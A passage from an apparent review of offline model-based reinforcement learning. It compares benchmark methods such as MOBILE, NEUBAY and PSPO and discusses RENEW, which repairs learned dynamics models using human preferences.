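The top seven methods are within nine points of one another on the nine datasets. That is less than the difference between MOBILE's scores in two other papers, so the order of these seven is uncertain. Some of them take the worst case, some penalise uncertainty and some average over models. On these datasets, implementation quality seems to matter at least as much as the criterion.

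The benchmark scores for NEUBAY and PSPO come from the same simulators that produced the data, so they do not show how either method would perform in a changed environment. A worst-case set can include changes such as worn motors or a heavier torso if its radius is large enough, whereas a posterior fitted to the original environment need not include them.

### Correcting the model with human preferences

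All these methods have to decide what to assume where the dataset lacks information. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in July 2026, instead uses human preferences to repair the learned model. In their maze example, a person who prefers a route around the wall to an imagined route through it supplies a fact missing from the dataset. Such answers can rule out models that the recorded transitions cannot. But they are also new data, so the agent is no longer learning from a fixed dataset alone. People can also correct only the errors they notice, and although they would easily spot a robot walking through a wall, they could easily miss a slightly wrong friction coefficient.
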